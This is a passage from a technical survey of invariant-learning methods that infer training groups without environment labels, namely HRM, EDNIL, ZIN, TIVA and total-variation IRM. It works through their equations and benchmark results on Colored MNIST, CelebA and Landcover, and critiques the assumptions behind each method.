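Here $q_j$ is the share of the data in cluster $j$, and $h_j$ is large when rule $j$ predicts the label well. The algorithm alternates between estimating which cluster each example belongs to and refitting the rules. Two examples that look alike can end up in different clusters if their labels follow different rules.

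The prediction step treats the clusters as environments and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\mathcal{L}^e] + \lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^e)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the average loss in group $e$ plus a charge for every variable that the mask keeps, and $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters. The penalty is positive when a training step would change the parameters differently in different groups. The new mask then gives a new $\Psi$, and the loop starts again.

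If $\sigma$ is small and two rules together fit every example, the clustering objective equals the entropy of the cluster sizes plus a constant. On pooled Colored MNIST, splitting the images by whether colour matches the label gives clusters of 85% and 15% and an entropy of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for splitting by whether shape matches and 0.69 for splitting by class. HRM's first clustering step should therefore split by colour match, which gives the lowest entropy. These are the same groups that EIIL chooses, so HRM should make the same mistake on MCOLOR, where colour is invariant. The loop would then reinforce the mistake, because it would keep clustering by colour.

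Liu and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the label's relation to the spurious variables can change arbitrarily between environments. The second is that adding the invariant variables to the spurious ones reduces a model's error at least as much in another environment as in the one where it was trained. From these they prove that the label's distribution given the spurious variables alone differs between environments at least as much as its distribution given all the variables. Removing the invariant variables should therefore make the clusters easier to separate. For the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.044 given colour alone and 0.039 given both features, so the gain there is small.

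Another theorem shows that if either half of the loop has found the right answer, a correct solution exists for the other half. It does not show that the loop reaches that answer from a poor start, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the clustering converges.

### Does repeating the loop help?

In the main simulation, Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 training examples from two environments. One in ten variables was spurious. In the first environment, which supplied 95% of the examples, they were more likely to keep examples whose spurious variables were close to the outcome. In the second, they did the reverse, but more weakly. They tested on ten environments in which the relation between the spurious variables and the outcome ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

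| | 10 variables, mean error | 10 variables, worst error | 40 variables, mean error | 40 variables, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.528 | 0.719 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 | 0.542 | 0.727 |
| IRM, true environments | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.577 | 0.477 | 0.553 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.449 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.482 |

A single round did better than ERM, and repeating the loop removed most of the remaining gap between the mean and worst errors. Liu and colleagues also found that the final groups differed from each other more than the true environments did.

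In a second simulation, the spurious variable was an effect of the outcome, and the noise in that effect varied between environments. With nine invariant variables and one spurious one, HRM's error was 0.317 in the first training environment and 0.320 in the most distant test environment. IRM's error rose from 0.306 to 0.392, and EIIL's rose from 0.075 to 1.884. When HRM was limited to one round, its error in the distant environment was 1.430, so the first clusters were much worse than the final ones.

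These simulations suit HRM because the spurious relation varies widely in training and reverses in the first simulation. On real records of car insurance, incomes and house prices, HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments. The insurance data were partly artificial because the team created a correlation between sex and buying insurance, then reversed it for testing.

### From variables to images

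A pixel is neither invariant nor spurious, so a mask over pixels cannot separate shape from colour. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) moves the loop into a space where a neural network behaves approximately like a linear model. For a network $f_w$ with initial weights $w_0$, it represents each input by its neural tangent features, $\phi(x) = \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. A network can have millions of weights, so the method compresses these features to 10–25 components.

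Invariant learning on the compressed features $\Psi(x)$ gives a direction $\theta_{inv}$, which plays the part of HRM's mask. Before the next clustering, Kernelized HRM subtracts the part of each example that lies along this direction:

$$\Psi_V(x) = \Psi(x) - \frac{\langle \Psi(x), \theta_{inv}\rangle}{\|\theta_{inv}\|^2}\,\theta_{inv}.$$

The clustering rules then use only $\Psi_V$. The network trains on the ordinary loss plus a term that encourages its output to change along $\theta_{inv}$.

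To test this, Liu and colleagues mixed invariant and spurious variables with a random rotation, so that no single input was purely invariant or purely spurious. A spurious attribute matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, between 70% and 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

| Test accuracy | Second environment at 70% | Second environment at 80% |
|---|---|---|
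| ERM | 40.0% | 25.4% |
| HRM | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| IRM, true environments | 60.6% | 40.1% |
| Kernelized HRM, one round | 67.1% | 61.9% |
| Kernelized HRM, full loop | 72.4% | 69.3% |

IRM lost 20 points when the true environments became more alike, while Kernelized HRM lost only three. Kernelized HRM's clusters, like EIIL's groups, can differ from each other more than the environments that produced the data. Its accuracy also varied little with the number of clusters, ranging from 66.8% to 69.8% for two to five.

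On a small version of Colored MNIST, with 5,000 training images and 20% of labels flipped, Kernelized HRM scored 64.8% in the test environment, compared with 10.6% for ERM, 28.2% for HRM and 54.2% for EIIL. The clearest evidence that the feedback matters is that Kernelized HRM scored only 29.6% after one round. IRM with the true environments scored 46.8%, well below its usual result, but it had few training images, and the team did not use test data to choose its settings, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues did.

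### EDNIL

Kernelized HRM is expensive for large networks, and its results vary between runs. Huang, Liao and colleagues addressed both problems with EDNIL, which they describe in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*. They begin with two conditions, taken from Lin and colleagues, that the inferred groups $\mathcal{E}_{learn}$ should satisfy:

$$H(Y \mid X_c) = H(Y \mid X_c, \mathcal{E}_{learn}), \qquad H(Y \mid X_v) - H(Y \mid X_v, \mathcal{E}_{learn}) > 0.$$

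Knowing the group must not help predict the label from the invariant features $X_c$, but it must help predict the label from the spurious features $X_v$. On pooled Colored MNIST, splitting by whether colour matches the label satisfies both conditions. The uncertainty about the label given shape stays at 0.56, while the uncertainty given colour falls from 0.42 to zero. Splitting by class violates the first condition.

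EDNIL replaces the clusters with a network that has a shared body $\Psi$ and one output head $f^e$ for each group. An example belongs to group $e$ with probability

$$P(e \mid x,y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. Three losses train this network:

- The diversification loss raises the probability of each example's most likely group, which makes the other heads fit that example worse.
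- The label independence loss penalises groups that reveal the class.
- The invariance preserving loss is the variance, across groups, of the current invariant model's risk.

The last of these provides the feedback from the invariant model to the clustering. It has the same form as the V-REx penalty, but here the model is fixed and the groups change to make the variance small. This protects the features that the invariant model already uses, so it would also protect colour if the model still relied on it. The invariant model is a separate network that trains with IRM on the resulting groups, and it and the clustering network update in turn.

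Huang and colleagues chose settings using validation data with the same distribution as the training data, and they inferred the groups in the validation data too. The table gives accuracy in the worst test condition. The team gave IRM ideal groups built from the known spurious feature. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and its worst condition contains pairs that a model reading only the second sentence gets confidently wrong.

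| | Adult-Confounded | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.7% | 21.7% | 72.8% | 52.6% |
| EIIL | 70.2% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 51.7% |
| Kernelized HRM | 67.9% | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| EDNIL | 77.5% | 75.2% | 78.6% | 54.5% |
| IRM, ideal groups | 78.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 56.9% |

EDNIL was as accurate as training with ideal groups on Colored MNIST and came close on the census data, but it beat ERM on SNLI by only about two points. The comparison with Kernelized HRM on Colored MNIST is uneven because that method trained on 5,000 images and the others on 50,000. On the census data, EDNIL's accuracy fell by about five points, to 72.5%, without the feedback, and to 41.3% without the label independence loss, which prevents a split by class. Most of its advantage over ERM therefore depended on that loss.

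The team also varied how often colour matched the label in training, from 90% down to 70%, while shape matched it 80% of the time. EDNIL's results stayed closer to those of IRM with ideal groups than EIIL's or Kernelized HRM's did. How well each feature predicts the label in the pooled data cannot explain this, because colour is the stronger predictor at 90% and the weaker one at 70%. A likely explanation is that colour is easier for the network to learn. EDNIL would then rely on a further unstated assumption, that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the invariant one.

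EDNIL assumes that the environment affects only the spurious features, which are effects of the label. Real environments often differ in their class mix too, as when one hospital treats sicker patients, and the label independence loss would then steer EDNIL away from the true groups. The second condition is also weak, since it holds if the label's relation to just one of several spurious features varies, whereas the guarantee of Zhou and colleagues requires variation in every spurious direction.

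*ProME* (2026) also connects grouping with training. It uses a checkpoint of its representation to split the data into low-margin and high-margin examples, then trains that representation further. It needs no group labels for the training data but, unlike HRM and EDNIL, does need them for validation.

### Clustering by appearance

An older approach groups images that look alike, whatever their labels. Matsuura and Harada (2019), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, assume that an image's environment shows in its style, such as whether it is a photograph or a sketch. They describe style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the lower layers of a network, and cluster these statistics with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest cluster centre. They repeat the clustering after every pass through the data and match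 new clusters to old ones to keep the numbering consistent.

Their model trains a second network to predict an image's cluster from its features, and trains the feature extractor to make this prediction difficult. The aim is for the features to have the same distribution in every cluster. Invariance penalties like those in IRM and V-REx, which the model does not use, aim instead for the label to have the same relation to the features in every cluster.

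The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Matsuura and Harada trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With AlexNet, an early image network, average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training, 74.4% with three clusters and 74.1% with the true styles. Clustering on raw network outputs instead of style statistics gave 72.5%. On VLCS, where all the images are photographs, the best gain was only half a percentage point. The clusters in PACS matched the original styles much better than they matched the classes, which supports the assumption about style for that data set.

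Clusters like these can still provide no useful signal for an invariance penalty. Suppose half of the pooled Colored MNIST images are bright and half are dark, independently of everything else, and a clustering algorithm separates the two groups. The table compares this split with two others.

| Groups | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | Label 1 among red images | Label 1 among digits 5–9 |
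|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, dark | 85%, 85% | 75%, 75% | 85%, 85% | 75%, 75% |
| Red, green | 85%, 85% | 75%, 75% | 85%, no red images | 94%, 35% |
| Colour matches label, does not match | 100%, 0% | 75%, 75% | 100%, 0% | 75%, 75% |

Neither feature's relation to the label changes between bright and dark images, so V-REx and IRMv1 do not penalise the colour predictor. The same would be true if the digits were grouped by writer. Grouping by brightness would help only if colour were more reliable in one group than in the other, for instance because bright images came from a source where colour matched the label more often.

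Clustering by the spurious feature can be worse. When the two groups are red images and green images, V-REx and IRMv1 still detect nothing, but shape violates the full invariance constraint because the groups contain different mixes of classes. Colour satisfies the constraint because no colour appears in both groups, so there is nothing to compare. Clustering Waterbirds by background would cause the same problem.

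Recent work still uses appearance clusters, though often for other purposes. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) clusters features from pretrained models, including image generators, and gives the classifier each cluster's centre as an extra input instead of adding a penalty. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026) groups similar images into small sets and then clusters those sets. It repeats the clustering and matches the clusters between passes, much as Matsuura and Harada did.

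*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking constructed groups before applying a penalty on the variance of risks. At least one input feature must share 0.05 nats of information with the group, on the view that the penalty otherwise has no effect. The Colored MNIST example shows that this check can mislead. The bright–dark split passes because brightness completely reveals the group, sharing 0.69 nats with it, yet the penalty does nothing. The split by whether colour matches the label fails because neither colour nor shape alone reveals the group, yet V-REx heavily penalises the colour predictor. A more relevant check would measure whether the relation between the label and some feature differs between the groups.

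## What side information is enough to form useful groups?

Side information, such as when or where an example was recorded, can replace environment labels if it meets two conditions. It must add no information about the target label beyond what the invariant features provide, and it must separate examples in which the spurious features relate differently to that label. Lin and colleagues proved this for their method, ZIN, and also proved that pooled data alone are not enough. The user chooses the variables, and ZIN learns how to divide their values into groups.

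### How ZIN forms groups

A small neural network $\rho$ reads only the side information $z$ and outputs $K$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The $k$-th number, $\rho^{(k)}(z)$, is the share of the example that goes to group $k$. The loss in group $k$ weights each example by its share:

$$\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^{(k)}(z_i)\,\ell\big(f_\omega(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

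Here $\Phi$ extracts the features and $f_\omega$ is the classifier. ZIN then solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\;\mathcal R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the average loss on the pooled data and $\omega_k$ is a separate classifier for group $k$ that uses the same features. Each term in the sum is the amount by which a group's own classifier beats the shared one. If the features have the same relation to the label everywhere, a separate classifier gains nothing. The network $\rho$ learns to make the sum as large as possible, while the predictor learns to keep both the loss and the sum small.

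With cross-entropy loss, the best possible classifiers and each example in exactly one group, the penalty equals

$$H(Y\mid\Phi(X))-H(Y\mid\Phi(X),\rho(Z)),$$

which is how much knowing the group helps to predict the label once the features are known. The table works this out for Colored MNIST, with the environment number as side information.

| Features used | Loss | Penalty | Loss + 30 × penalty |
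|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0.722 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.611 |

ERM would use both features. ZIN uses shape alone once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

The practical version replaces the penalty with squared gradients, as in IRMv1, and trains in two stages. First the predictor minimises the ordinary loss while $\rho$ maximises the penalty. Then $\rho$ stays fixed while the predictor minimises the loss and the penalty together. The first stage resembles EIIL because the groups reveal whatever an ERM model has learned. However, $\rho$ can only separate examples whose side information differs. Lin and colleagues used two groups by default and found that the number of groups made little difference.

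### Two conditions

The first condition protects the invariant features $X_v$. For every function $\rho$,

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v).$$

For example, among patients with the same invariant features, the share who are ill must be the same in every group that $\rho$ could form. The condition must hold for every $\rho$ because ZIN searches for the grouping with the largest penalty. It holds whenever the label is independent of $Z$ given $X_v$, since $\rho(Z)$ cannot contain more information than $Z$.

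The second condition exposes the spurious features. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there must be some $\rho$ and a constant $C>0$ such that

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C.$$

For each spurious feature, some way of grouping the examples must change that feature's relation to the label. EDNIL's version of this condition does not cover every spurious feature.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Lin and colleagues assume that ZIN selects from a list of observed features and that its classifiers are flexible enough. They also assume that every feature adds some information about the label, and that combining a spurious feature with others leaves at least a fraction $\delta$ of its penalty. Any feature set with a spurious member then has a penalty of at least $\delta C$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $H(Y)/(\delta C)$, the weighted penalty exceeds $H(Y)$, the loss from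 ignoring the input. The invariant features have no penalty and a loss of at most $H(Y)$, so their loss plus weighted penalty is lower. Dropping one of them would raise the loss without reducing the penalty. On Colored MNIST this bound on $\lambda$ is about 81, although 24 is enough, because the proof covers the worst case.

Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN to work. If the first fails, $\rho$ can produce groups in which the invariant features look unstable, and a large $\lambda$ drives the predictor away from them. If the second fails for some spurious feature, no grouping penalises that feature, so the predictor can add it to the invariant features and lower its loss without a penalty. This last step also assumes that features which satisfy the invariance constraint separately satisfy it together.

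Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear mixtures of features, but not to the general non-linear feature extractors that image tasks usually need. In the theorem, $\rho$ can also produce a different grouping for each feature set. The practical version fixes one grouping after the first stage, so this single grouping has to expose every spurious feature at once.

### Why the label makes a bad grouping variable

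If the side information includes the label, the network $\rho$ can put each class in its own group, so the group determines the label. The penalty then becomes $H(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ and the whole objective becomes $(1+\lambda)\,H(Y\mid\Phi(X))$. This is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, so ZIN prefers the same features as ERM.

An example's identity, such as its row number in the data set, causes the same problem because a flexible enough network can use it to look up the example's label. Lin and colleagues point out that this case includes EIIL, which gives every example its own free probability. Their result shows that such a method can pick harmful groups, not that it always does. EIIL looks for the groups that are worst for one fixed reference model, and on Colored MNIST, shape remains an invariant feature across those groups.

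Lin and colleagues tested the conditions in a simulation where each example had two map coordinates. The spurious feature's reliability changed along one coordinate but not the other, and the invariant feature matched the label 80% of the time.

| Variables used to form groups | First condition | Second condition | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | holds | holds | 78.8% | 77.3% |
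| The relevant coordinate | holds | holds | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The irrelevant coordinate | holds | fails | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input | fails | holds | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | fails | holds | 71.1% | 58.9% |

ERM's worst accuracy was 16.6%, so the irrelevant coordinate didn't help, as the theory predicts. Adding it to the relevant one did no harm. With the input and the label as side information, ZIN did much better than ERM, although the exact objective should have led to the same features as ERM. ZIN's 58.9% is almost the same as EIIL's 58.7%, probably because the practical version of ZIN also forms its groups against an ERM model and then keeps them fixed.

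ZIN can also merge environments that do not need to be separate. In another version of the simulation, the spurious feature was 99.9% reliable in two of the four true environments and 70% reliable in the other two. ZIN combined the matching pairs and reached a worst accuracy of 87.2%, while IRM, given all four true environments, reached 82.2%. ZIN still led by 2.5 points when all four reliabilities differed, so merging duplicates probably explains only part of the 5-point gain.

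### Choosing the variables

The first condition is easiest to judge with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Lin and colleagues recommend variables that are connected to the label only through the invariant features, or not at all. For instance, a clinic's location may affect the age of its patients, and age may affect their risk of a disease. If location has no other link to the disease, knowing it doesn't help predict a patient's risk once age is known. Location can still be useful for forming groups, because clinics in different places may use different scanners, which leave different misleading marks on the images.

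A direct effect of the label, such as the drug a doctor prescribes after the diagnosis, is a bad choice of side information. Suppose the side information on Colored MNIST were an effect of the label that matched it 90% of the time. The penalty would be 0.29 for shape and 0.20 for colour. Colour also has the lower ordinary loss, so ZIN would select colour over shape at any $\lambda$. A direct cause of the label that is missing from the input creates the same problem, because it helps predict the label even when the recorded invariant features are known.

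Lin and colleagues suggest using as many variables as possible that meet the first condition, because each one gives $\rho$ more ways to expose a spurious feature. But one variable that fails the condition can make the whole list unsuitable, because $\rho$ can use that variable alone. Checking whether the variables meet the condition requires knowledge of what causes the label, and ZIN cannot learn this from the data.

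A simpler approach is to decide in advance which inputs describe the conditions and cluster on those. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* does this with k-means, then merges the smallest cluster into its nearest neighbour until every group has enough examples for a stable penalty. The user must first separate the invariant inputs from the rest, which is much of what invariant learning is meant to learn. The merging rule uses only the distance between clusters, so it may combine groups in which a spurious feature behaves differently.

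### CelebA: more annotations

In the CelebA experiment, the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. Lin and colleagues selected the training photographs so that most women were smiling and most men were not, and reversed or weakened this pattern in the test photographs. They did not give ZIN the gender labels, so it formed groups from up to seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under eyes and chubby.

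| Method | Training accuracy | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, one annotation | 90.6% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four annotations | 83.6% | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven annotations | 83.1% | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM, environments based on gender | 81.3% | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using one annotation gave no improvement over ERM, which suggests that it could not divide the photographs into groups where gender and smiling were related differently. With four or seven annotations, training accuracy fell and worst test accuracy rose, as one would expect if the model relied less on gender. Using seven annotations closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and IRM.

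The experiment does not show which annotations helped, and at least one is doubtful under the paper's own rule. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so annotators may be more likely to record high cheekbones for people who are smiling, which would make the annotation partly an effect of the label. If so, ZIN can work despite some violation of the first condition, although the theory does not establish how much.

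### Landcover: place or climate

The Landcover task is to classify land cover into one of six types, such as grassland, from a series of satellite measurements. Lin and colleagues trained on locations outside Africa and tested on locations in Africa. They formed groups using either latitude and longitude or six climate variables averaged over time. They took the ERM figures from earlier work.

| Method | Test accuracy outside Africa | Test accuracy in Africa |
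|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| ERM with climate as an extra input | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| EIIL | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| ZIN, climate | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| ZIN, location | 72.2% | 66.1% |

Climate partly determines what grows in a place, so it carries direct information about the label and breaks the first condition. Lin and colleagues say this is why location did better. Climate was still more useful for forming groups than as an extra input. Adding it as an input raised accuracy in the training regions but lowered it in Africa.

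Location may also fail the first condition. It affects land cover through climate and soil, so it meets that condition only if the satellite measurements capture those influences. Using location outperformed EIIL, which used no side information, by 1.3 points, but the paper does not report variation between runs for this task. The results agree with the advice to avoid direct causes, but they are weak evidence that location meets the conditions.

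### TIVA: looking for side information inside the input

ZIN requires the user to know which variables are safe. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, tried to find them automatically. Their method, TIVA, looks inside the input for features that are independent of the label and uses them to form groups. It solves the same kind of problem as ZIN, but $\rho$ now receives $u(X)$, a part of the input that must satisfy

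$$I(u(X),Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Independence from the label is something one can test on pooled data. Independence *given the invariant features*, which ZIN needs, is not, because nobody yet knows which features are invariant.

Lemma 1 of the paper connects the two. It makes two standard assumptions about the causal graph. The Markov property implies that a variable is independent of everything that is not one of its direct or indirect effects, once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that the data contain no independence except those the graph implies. The proof then has three steps:

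1. The graph does not make a label independent of its own effects, so under faithfulness every effect of the label depends on it.
2. If $u(X)$ is independent of the label, it therefore contains no effects of the label.
3. By the Markov property, the label is independent of $u(X)$ given its direct causes. Those causes are the invariant features $X_v$, so ZIN's first condition holds.

The second condition is that the input must contain features that are independent of the label, and grouping by them must change every spurious feature's relation to the label. For example, each image might have a scanner number printed in the corner. Suppose the proportion of ill patients is the same for every scanner, but a certain kind of blur indicates illness more reliably on some scanners than on others. The scanner number alone doesn't help predict illness, but it does once we know whether the image is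 blurred.

Random noise is also independent of the label, but it cannot be used to form useful groups. When Tan and colleagues replaced the time variable in a simulation with noise, TIVA's worst accuracy was 55.0%, close to ERM's 57.3%. When they added noise alongside the time variable, the selection step accepted both, but $\rho$ barely depended on the noise.

### Why TIVA does not contradict the impossibility theorem

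The impossibility theorem assumes only that the process could have produced the pooled data. Its proof builds an alternative process by turning the features that were not invariant into direct causes of the label. Suppose one of these features is a scanner number that is independent of the label. Faithfulness then rules out the alternative process, because it does not allow a direct cause to be independent of its effect.

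This helps only if the input contains such a variable. In the earlier example with shape and colour alone, both features depend on the label in both processes, so neither can serve as $u(X)$. TIVA therefore still needs side information, which it assumes is already in the input. It also assumes that the causal graph has no misleading independences.

Causal discovery methods use the same two assumptions to recover parts of a causal graph, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these methods could identify more independences than TIVA does. They argue that the methods are hard to use here because individual pixels are unlikely to be causal variables and general tests of conditional independence are difficult.

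### When independence misleads

Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel. Suppose an infection becomes more likely with age and causes fever, but old patients run lower temperatures than young ones. Half the patients are infected. Three quarters of the infected patients are old, compared with one quarter of the uninfected patients.

| Share with a fever | Old patients | Young patients | All patients |
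|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Not infected | 20% | 60% | 50% |

Infection raises the chance of fever by 20 percentage points at either age, and old age lowers it by 40. These effects cancel in the last column, so fever is independent of infection in the pooled data, and TIVA could use it to form groups. But fever is an effect of infection, so patients of the same age are more likely to be infected if they have a fever. Among old patients, 86% of those with a fever are infected, compared with 69% of those without. Among young patients, the figures are 31% and 14%. Grouping by fever therefore makes age look unstable, and age receives a penalty even though it is the invariant feature.

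Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in most natural data, which is the usual defence of faithfulness. But in a finite data set, approximate cancellation can look exact. If old age lowered the chance of fever by 36 percentage points instead of 40, the overall fever rates would differ by two points, which is usually too small a difference to detect in a sample of 1,000 patients. Researchers can also create cancellation deliberately by choosing healthy patients who match the ill ones on some measurement.

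Faithfulness can also fail harmlessly. In TIVA's simulation, time affects how the spurious feature relates to the label, but the feature's overall distribution is the same at every time because the two classes are symmetric. Time and the spurious feature are therefore independent, even though time directly affects the feature. The lemma still holds because it only requires the label to depend on variables like time when the label causes them.

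A more serious gap appears when TIVA learns new features instead of selecting existing ones. The lemma covers variables in the causal graph, but a learned feature can combine several variables and need not behave like any one of them. In pooled Colored MNIST, for example, shape and colour indicate the same class for 67.5% of the images with each label. A feature that records whether they agree is therefore independent of the label and passes TIVA's test.

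| Groups | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 94% | 94% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 35% | 65% |

Grouping by agreement makes shape look less stable than colour, with a ZIN penalty of 0.21 for shape and 0.07 for colour. This requires only that the two classes be symmetric and equally common, not that influences happen to balance. A constraint on mutual information with the label can therefore allow a feature that violates the first condition.

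### TIVA's results

Tan and colleagues built two versions of TIVA. TIVA-s, for tables of variables, first learns which inputs help to predict the label, then uses the inputs it excluded to form groups. This can fail if two inputs are nearly identical, because the method may exclude one as redundant even though that input depends on the label. TIVA-f, for images and long sequences, learns to split the input into two parts. One part must be useless for predicting the label, and the two together must be enough to reconstruct the input.

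| Method | CelebA, worst test accuracy | Landcover, outside Africa | Landcover, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| EIIL | 50.5% | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| ZIN | 67.3% | 72.2% | 66.1% |
| TIVA-s | 45.7% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| TIVA-f | 60.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |

On CelebA, TIVA-f did well for a method that received only images, but it remained seven points behind ZIN with its annotations. TIVA-s did slightly worse than ERM, probably because switching off whole components of an image representation does not isolate the unrelated information. The method learned two groups, and 64.6% of photographs in one and 36.6% in the other showed a smiling woman or an unsmiling man. Gender therefore predicted smiling in opposite directions in the two groups, as the second condition requires.

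On Landcover, both versions of TIVA beat ZIN in Africa but lost more accuracy elsewhere. Their inputs included latitude and longitude, the variables that ZIN used, but no one specified that TIVA should use them. TIVA also had a slightly lower error than ZIN on house prices.

In the simulations, time was always one of the inputs, so a suitable variable existed by design. TIVA-s came close to ZIN when the spurious feature's reliability changed a lot between periods. In the hardest of six settings, where that reliability changed only from 99.9% to 90%, TIVA-s's worst accuracy was 34.8%, compared with 7.6% for ERM and 64.7% for ZIN.

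### The total-variation version of IRM

Another line of work changes the penalty and lets the user decide where the groups come from. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, showed that the IRM penalty is a total variation of the risk with respect to the classifier, based on squared gradients. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its whole range. They proposed a version that averages the absolute gradients over the environments and then squares the result, which makes it react less to one extreme environment. For example, gradients of 0.17 and 0 in two environments give a penalty of about 0.007, half of what averaging the squares gives.

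Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let the weight of the penalty change during training. Their OOD-TV-IRM needs environment labels and ignores side information. OOD-TV-Minimax does the opposite, forming groups from side information as ZIN does:

$$\min_{\Phi}\Big\{\mathbb E_w[R(w\circ\Phi)]+\max_{\rho,\Psi}\;\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\,\big(\mathbb E_{w\leftarrow\rho}\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|\,\big]\big)^2\Big\}.$$

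The expectation $\mathbb E_{w\leftarrow\rho}$ averages over the groups that $\rho$ forms, and $\lambda$ is now a small network with parameters $\Psi$ that takes the predictor's parameters as input. ZIN is the case with squared gradients and a fixed $\lambda$.

For a given predictor, the inner maximisation always pushes $\lambda$ upwards, limited only by the bounds on the parameters and the length of training. In effect, the penalty grows as training goes on. The paper proves that the parameters converge, but it does so by shrinking the steps so quickly that their total length is finite, which does not show that the parameters converge to a solution.

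The table gives the worst result over the test environments. Higher accuracy and lower squared error are better. "Absolute" and "squared" refer to the gradients.

| Method | Source of groups | CelebA | Landcover | Adult income | House prices, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | environment labels | 74.1% | 64.3% | 80.5% | 0.638 |
| OOD-TV-IRM, absolute | environment labels | 75.6% | 66.4% | 82.0% | 0.476 |
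| ZIN | side information | 60.3% | 64.7% | 80.6% | 0.447 |
| Minimax-TV, absolute, fixed $\lambda$ | side information | 55.4% | 65.5% | 79.6% | 0.474 |
| OOD-TV-Minimax, absolute | side information | 61.8% | 65.7% | 80.9% | 0.371 |
| OOD-TV-Minimax, squared | side information | 69.0% | 64.9% | 81.1% | 0.398 |

Switching ZIN to absolute gradients with a fixed $\lambda$ made it worse on three of the four tasks, while letting $\lambda$ change improved every version. The adjustable weight therefore helped these methods more than total variation with absolute gradients did. On Landcover, however, the versions that used side information gained only about 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs, while those that used environment labels gained about 2.5.

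Methods that used side information did not match those that used environment labels on CelebA, but they did better on house prices. The environment labels for house prices were five ten-year periods that the researchers had defined by hand, while the side-information methods learned their own grouping from the year each house was built.

Wang and colleagues also report a simulation with worst accuracies of up to 88.8%, but these do not fit the set-up they describe. The invariant feature matches the label 80% of the time, and the spurious feature matches it half the time across the four test environments combined. No single rule could therefore average more than 80% across these environments, so its worst accuracy could not exceed 80% either.

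Their results on images are hard to interpret for a different reason. On a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, they formed groups from each image's average red, green and blue values. OOD-TV-Minimax scored 96.7% with squared gradients, against 95.0% for ZIN and 82.4% for EIIL. Average colour is a function of the input and contains the spurious feature. It may be harmless when the digit's shape determines the label almost completely, because colour then adds no information about the label. On the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, grouping by colour would give shape a penalty of 0.21 and colour a penalty of zero. On NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles in different contexts, OOD-TV-Minimax with the same side information scored 78.7% on vehicles, against 71.8% for ZIN. The test images were a random fifth of those in each training context, so this did not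 test accuracy in new contexts.

The repeated experiments also change the ranking of the older methods. On CelebA, EIIL's worst accuracy rose from 50.5% in the original ZIN experiment to 72.4%, while ZIN's fell from 67.3% to 60.3%. EIIL received the seven annotations this time, which may explain some of its gain. On Landcover, TIVA fell from 68.3% to 53.5%. These changes between the two sets of runs are larger than most of the gaps between methods within either set, so the choice of side information is only one of several factors that affect the result.

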